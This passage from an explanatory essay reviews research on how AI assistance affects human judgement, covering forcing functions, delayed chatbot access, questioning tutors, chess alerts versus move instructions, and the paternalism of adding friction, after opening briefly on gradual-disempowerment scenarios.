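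*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios like this one for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose power. AI companies need electricity, chips, investors and enforceable contracts, and a society whose institutions had stopped serving people might not provide these for long. Strikes, unrest or expensive failures could halt the process before it became irreversible.

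Kulveit and colleagues' partial answer is that people might see no reason to object if the economy were growing and public services were improving. Countries that slowed down could also lose ground to those that didn't. The objection still makes permanent disempowerment seem less likely, but it relies on people recognising that something has gone wrong, which would be harder if they depended on the same AI systems to tell them how things were going.

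## Which ways of using and designing AI keep the user judging?

A hospital that wants Ruth to catch its AI's mistakes could hide the AI's verdict on each prescription until she has recorded her own. This is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that makes people think about a question before they can accept an AI's answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, trace the idea to medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts someone who is about to act on a first impression.

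Recording her own verdict gives Ruth something to compare with the AI's. It also makes their agreement informative, as it was with the pension questions. The main drawback is the time it takes. If recording a verdict takes a minute and she checks 200 prescriptions a day, she loses more than three hours, so a hospital would probably reserve this step for the most dangerous drugs.

In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues found that people followed wrong AI advice less when they had to decide before seeing it, or had to wait or ask for it, than when they got it straight away with an explanation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites other evidence that explanations often fail to prevent overreliance. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. But measures that make people think before accepting advice,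 known as forcing functions, don't always work either. In an experiment with 373 people on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, three of these measures didn't reduce the bias that came from AI recommendations. They worked especially badly for people with a low need for cognition (those less inclined to enjoy effortful thinking), who were also the most easily misled in some of the earlier experiments.

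### Waiting for the AI

Most of this research concerns single, quick choices. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, set 393 people a longer task. Participants read documents about pollution in a town called Bryn Bower, including a brochure on the chemical involved and an interview with a company founder on his 90th birthday, and then wrote an essay defending a decision. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and the researchers varied when they could use a GPT-4o chatbot. The essay scores, which mostly reflect the number of valid arguments, were:

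| Chatbot available | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

When people had 30 minutes, those who began alone scored about 1.2 points higher than those who began with the chatbot. No two of the four groups differed significantly. But if we pool them into two pairs, the gap is nearly three times its standard error, so it probably isn't due to chance. People who had the chatbot throughout also remembered less about the documents than those who never had it.

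People who got the chatbot only at the end made about as many arguments as people who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided. Presumably they had worked out a position first and then used the chatbot to find what they had missed, much as Ruth did when she asked for the case against the job.

When people had only ten minutes, the ranking reversed, and those who had to wait for the chatbot did worst. If Ruth has a queue at the counter, making her think first could leave her without a good answer of her own or time to use the AI's. People rated their own critical thinking about the same in every arrangement, so they may not be able to tell which one suits them.

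A similar rule didn't help students in Berlin. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 students 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook before a test without AI. Some had an AI tutor throughout, some had to read for ten minutes before it appeared, and some had only the book. Students with the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations above the book-only group. Those who had to read first scored 0.13 above it, which could easily be chance. Fischer and colleagues had predicted that reading first would lead to higher scores than having the tutor throughout. The gap between the two tutor groups is also uncertain, since one that large would turn up about one time in 15 if waiting made no difference.

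Students who had to wait for the tutor sent a burst of long questions as soon as it became available, and Fischer and colleagues think this disrupted their learning. Students with constant access asked little at first and more as they went on, so on average they didn't use the tutor to avoid reading.

Both experiments may be right, because reading first is different from answering first. The Berlin students were trying to understand an author's explanation and didn't have to commit to anything before the tutor appeared. In the Bryn Bower task, people had to reach their own verdict. If this explains the difference, Ruth has little to gain from struggling alone with the rules of a pension scheme, but she should decide what she thinks of the job before she asks an AI.

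### Questions, hints and objections

An AI system can also leave the judging to its user by giving her questions and objections instead of an answer. Gousopoulos (2026), in *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?*, tried this with 270 secondary-school students, who considered how a community should respond to climate change. Ninety investigated the question with an AI that asked for evidence, raised objections and mentioned people they had overlooked, but wouldn't make the decision for them. Another ninety did so with printed questions and a teacher's help. The rest had ordinary lessons.

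All the students filled in worksheets on seven steps of decision-making before and after, which coders scored from 7 to 28. The AI group gained 6.0 points, the group with printed questions 4.6, and the group with ordinary lessons 2.6. So the investigation itself accounts for about 2.0 of the AI group's 3.4-point advantage over ordinary lessons, leaving at most 1.4 for the AI. The AI's share may be smaller still, because only the AI group had a briefing on how to check an AI's claims, and because each group was made up of whole classes, so a few good teachers could have made some of the difference.

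The scores also look odd. Gousopoulos reports 1,890 before-and-after comparisons, and none shows a student getting worse at any step. When people grade teenagers' written work on a four-level scale, a few scores normally fall by chance.

No group in this study had an AI that simply gave answers, so we can't tell from it whether questions work better. In Bastani's trial, which made a similar comparison, the tutor that gave hints largely avoided the harm that ordinary GPT-4 did to exam results. But when the AI is wrong, holding back part of its answer gives people fewer chances to find the mistake. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which people were less likely to rely on wrong answers when they saw a partial solution than when they saw no explanation, and least likely when they saw a complete solution.

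Another approach is to question people about the AI's work. Ghosh and colleagues gave 214 people five writing tasks, in each of which an AI produced a plan and then a draft. Three of the drafts contained deliberate errors. One group had to identify assumptions behind the plan before judging the draft. A second had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

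Ghosh and colleagues conclude that looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most, but the reduction was significant only compared with the what-if exercise, not compared with doing no exercise. After they adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of judging a draft correctly were less than half as high for people who looked for assumptions as for people who did no exercise. The experiment therefore gives little support to adding either exercise.

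Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, want AI systems to create much more friction. They propose showing users several AI agents that disagree, including one that plays devil's advocate, so that the user has to decide between them. They haven't tested on users whether this friction improves judgement. Their data come from classifying 1,223 research papers, and they report that about two thirds of the field in 2026 still favoured making AI effortless to use.

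Xu and colleagues recognise that the proposal could go wrong if agents built on similar models debate each other but share the same mistakes, or if users end up confused instead of thinking harder. To distinguish confusion from effort, they suggest tracking users' eye movements, pupil size and brain activity.

A simpler problem is that a devil's advocate also argues against correct answers. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 yes/no questions, and Ruth would otherwise accept all its answers. If the devil's advocate talks her out of 3 of the 10 wrong answers and 5 of the 90 right ones, she finishes with 88 right instead of 90. Friction has to help her tell right answers from wrong ones, because doubting every answer more could easily make her less accurate.

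### Alerts and instructions

Suppose the hospital's AI detects that a patient's kidneys are failing. It could tell Ruth to halve the dose (an *action signal*) or only tell her to look at the prescription again (an *attention signal*). Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared the two signals in chess, and describe the results in *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* (INSEAD Knowledge). About 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles, played full games. In some games an AI showed them the best move at certain critical moments, in others it only told them that the moment was critical, and in others they had no help.

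Players did better with either kind of signal than with none. Those who saw the best move improved most on that move, but they made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed. Those who got only an alert improved less on that move but also played better afterwards. Poulidis and colleagues think that being shown the best move interrupted players' thinking and reduced their effort. One participant said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

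In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out that a strong game-playing program's best move assumes equally good moves will follow, and a person may not find them. Suppose the program's move wins if a player gets the next five moves exactly right and loses otherwise, and she gets them right 40 per cent of the time. A plainer move that would win 60 per cent of her games is better advice for her. Similarly, an AI might give Ruth a brilliant opening line for a salary negotiation but leave her with no idea how to answer the company's reply.

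Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the positions that followed an instructed move to players who had received no instruction. If these players also struggled, the positions would be at least part of the cause. If they played well, the instructions would be much more likely to have stopped people thinking.

Alerts suit people who already know what to look for. Alerts alone gave expert players over 70 per cent of the benefit of instructions, but gave weaker players less. Even the experts lost some of the benefit because they had to find the move themselves. In an emergency that loss could be too great, and Poulidis and colleagues accept that a pilot about to hit another aircraft needs an instruction.

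An alert also leaves the AI to choose which decisions deserve attention. If Ruth gets used to looking closely only at flagged prescriptions, she may miss a dangerous one that the AI passed over, which is one of the two forms of automation bias. The chess AI was extremely accurate, so we can't tell from the experiment how often this would happen with a less reliable one.

### Practising with less help

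People may also stay better judges if they do some of their work without AI. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes a 12-week training programme for more than 200 chess students, which Poulidis ran with Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani. All the students got automatic tips at important moments, and a randomly chosen group could also get help at any time by clicking a button. Students with the button played better during training games but improved by 30 per cent over the programme, compared with 64 per cent for those without it.

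Students with the button completed 24 per cent fewer training games, which probably explains some of this difference. But if improvement were proportional to the number of games, that alone would have cut the gain only from 64 per cent to about 49. The rest seems to depend on when students asked for help. Asking did a lot of harm on problems they could have solved with effort, but little on very easy or very hard ones. Stronger players lost as much as beginners, although students who already spent many hours a week on chess lost less.

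The researchers don't describe a group that trained without AI, so we don't know whether the automatic tips helped. Still, the programme suggests that people can improve a great deal while learning with AI, provided they don't control when it helps them.

People who already have a skill may need more than regular work without AI to keep it. The Polish endoscopists did nearly half of their examinations without AI in the months after it arrived, so if AI caused the fall in their detection rate, working without it that often didn't prevent the fall. But doctors don't find out from ordinary work which growths they have missed. Pilots in a simulator have someone to point out their mistakes, and feedback, together with money, helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject bad advice. Ruth would probably benefit more from checking 50 old prescriptions alone and then seeing which errors she had missed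 than from just working for a week without the AI.

### When people prefer the less helpful design

Ghosh and colleagues report that, in Buçinca's work, the designs that most reduced overreliance were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. A company that removed every feature its users complained about might therefore remove the ones that helped them most.

People don't dislike all friction, though. Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had tried both exercises and a version without them, and only one preferred the version without. In the main experiment, people who did both exercises found them more helpful than people who did just one. But doing both didn't significantly improve their accuracy, so people's approval isn't a good guide to what works either.

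The chess students' behaviour is harder to explain as a simple preference. They asked for help about five times a game in the first week and about 11 times by the twelfth, even though it slowed their progress and they knew they were relying on it too much. Many also said that clicking the button for help made training feel less rewarding.

A company that counted clicks would judge the help button a success, while one that counted completed games, or measured how well students played alone, would judge it a failure. A firm that sells chess training has some reason to remove the button, because its customers want to get better at chess. A firm that sells a general assistant has less reason to add friction, because its customers can switch to a rival that answers immediately, and few will ever test how well they do without the assistant.

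Xu and colleagues blame commercial AI's pursuit of "zero-friction" design for people's loss of judgement. Their count of research papers isn't evidence about companies' decisions, and the Berlin students did at least as well with the design that had less friction. But companies have a reason to prefer low-friction designs even when these make users' judgement worse. Employers could push for designs with more friction. A hospital that pays for an AI system also pays for the errors its pharmacists miss, so it has a reason to ask for such a design even if the pharmacists find it annoying.

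### Is it paternalistic to make people think first?

If Ruth asks an AI which pension pays more, she may reasonably object to having to guess before it tells her. She is an adult, and she may have already thought about the question and may prefer to spend her time on something else. Making her guess in order to improve her judgement would put the designer's goals ahead of hers.

One reply is that people would often endorse the restriction if they thought about it. The chess students, for example, had joined a programme to get better at chess and knew they were using the button too much, so taking it away would have served a goal they already had. That would be no more paternalistic than a piano teacher refusing to play a difficult bar for a pupil who is paying to learn how to play it.

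This reply doesn't justify adding friction everywhere. Ruth isn't trying to become a pension expert, so making her work out the answer herself doesn't serve any goal of hers. People can also know that they rely on something too much without wanting somebody to take it away. Many people think they watch too much television but would still be angry if the set switched itself off.

Designers can also be wrong about what helps. Fischer and colleagues expected students to learn more if they had to read first, but a university that acted on this would have restricted its students without helping them, and perhaps harmed them. The tutor most helped students who were less prone to procrastination and distraction, so a rule meant for people with poor self-control may hinder those with good self-control.

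It might be better to let people choose the restriction in advance. Before a game, a chess student could turn the button off for the next hour, when she isn't yet stuck and tempted to use it. Ruth could tell her assistant to answer pension questions directly but to ask for her own view first on anything about her career. This would respect her choice and keep her mood that evening from overriding it. No group in the chess experiment had this option, and people might just turn the restriction off again.

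The objection is much weaker when someone else bears the risk. Ruth's patients haven't agreed to let her approve prescriptions unread, so the hospital can make her record her own verdict even if she objects. The hospital still needs evidence that this catches more errors, because the experiment on predicting violence shows that it may not.

The objection is strongest for decisions like the job offer. A chess coach can justify withholding a move by pointing to the games her student later wins, but nobody can show Ruth that she'll choose a better life if she thinks before she asks the AI. The reason to make her think first is that the decision would then be her own, and only she can say how much that matters to her.
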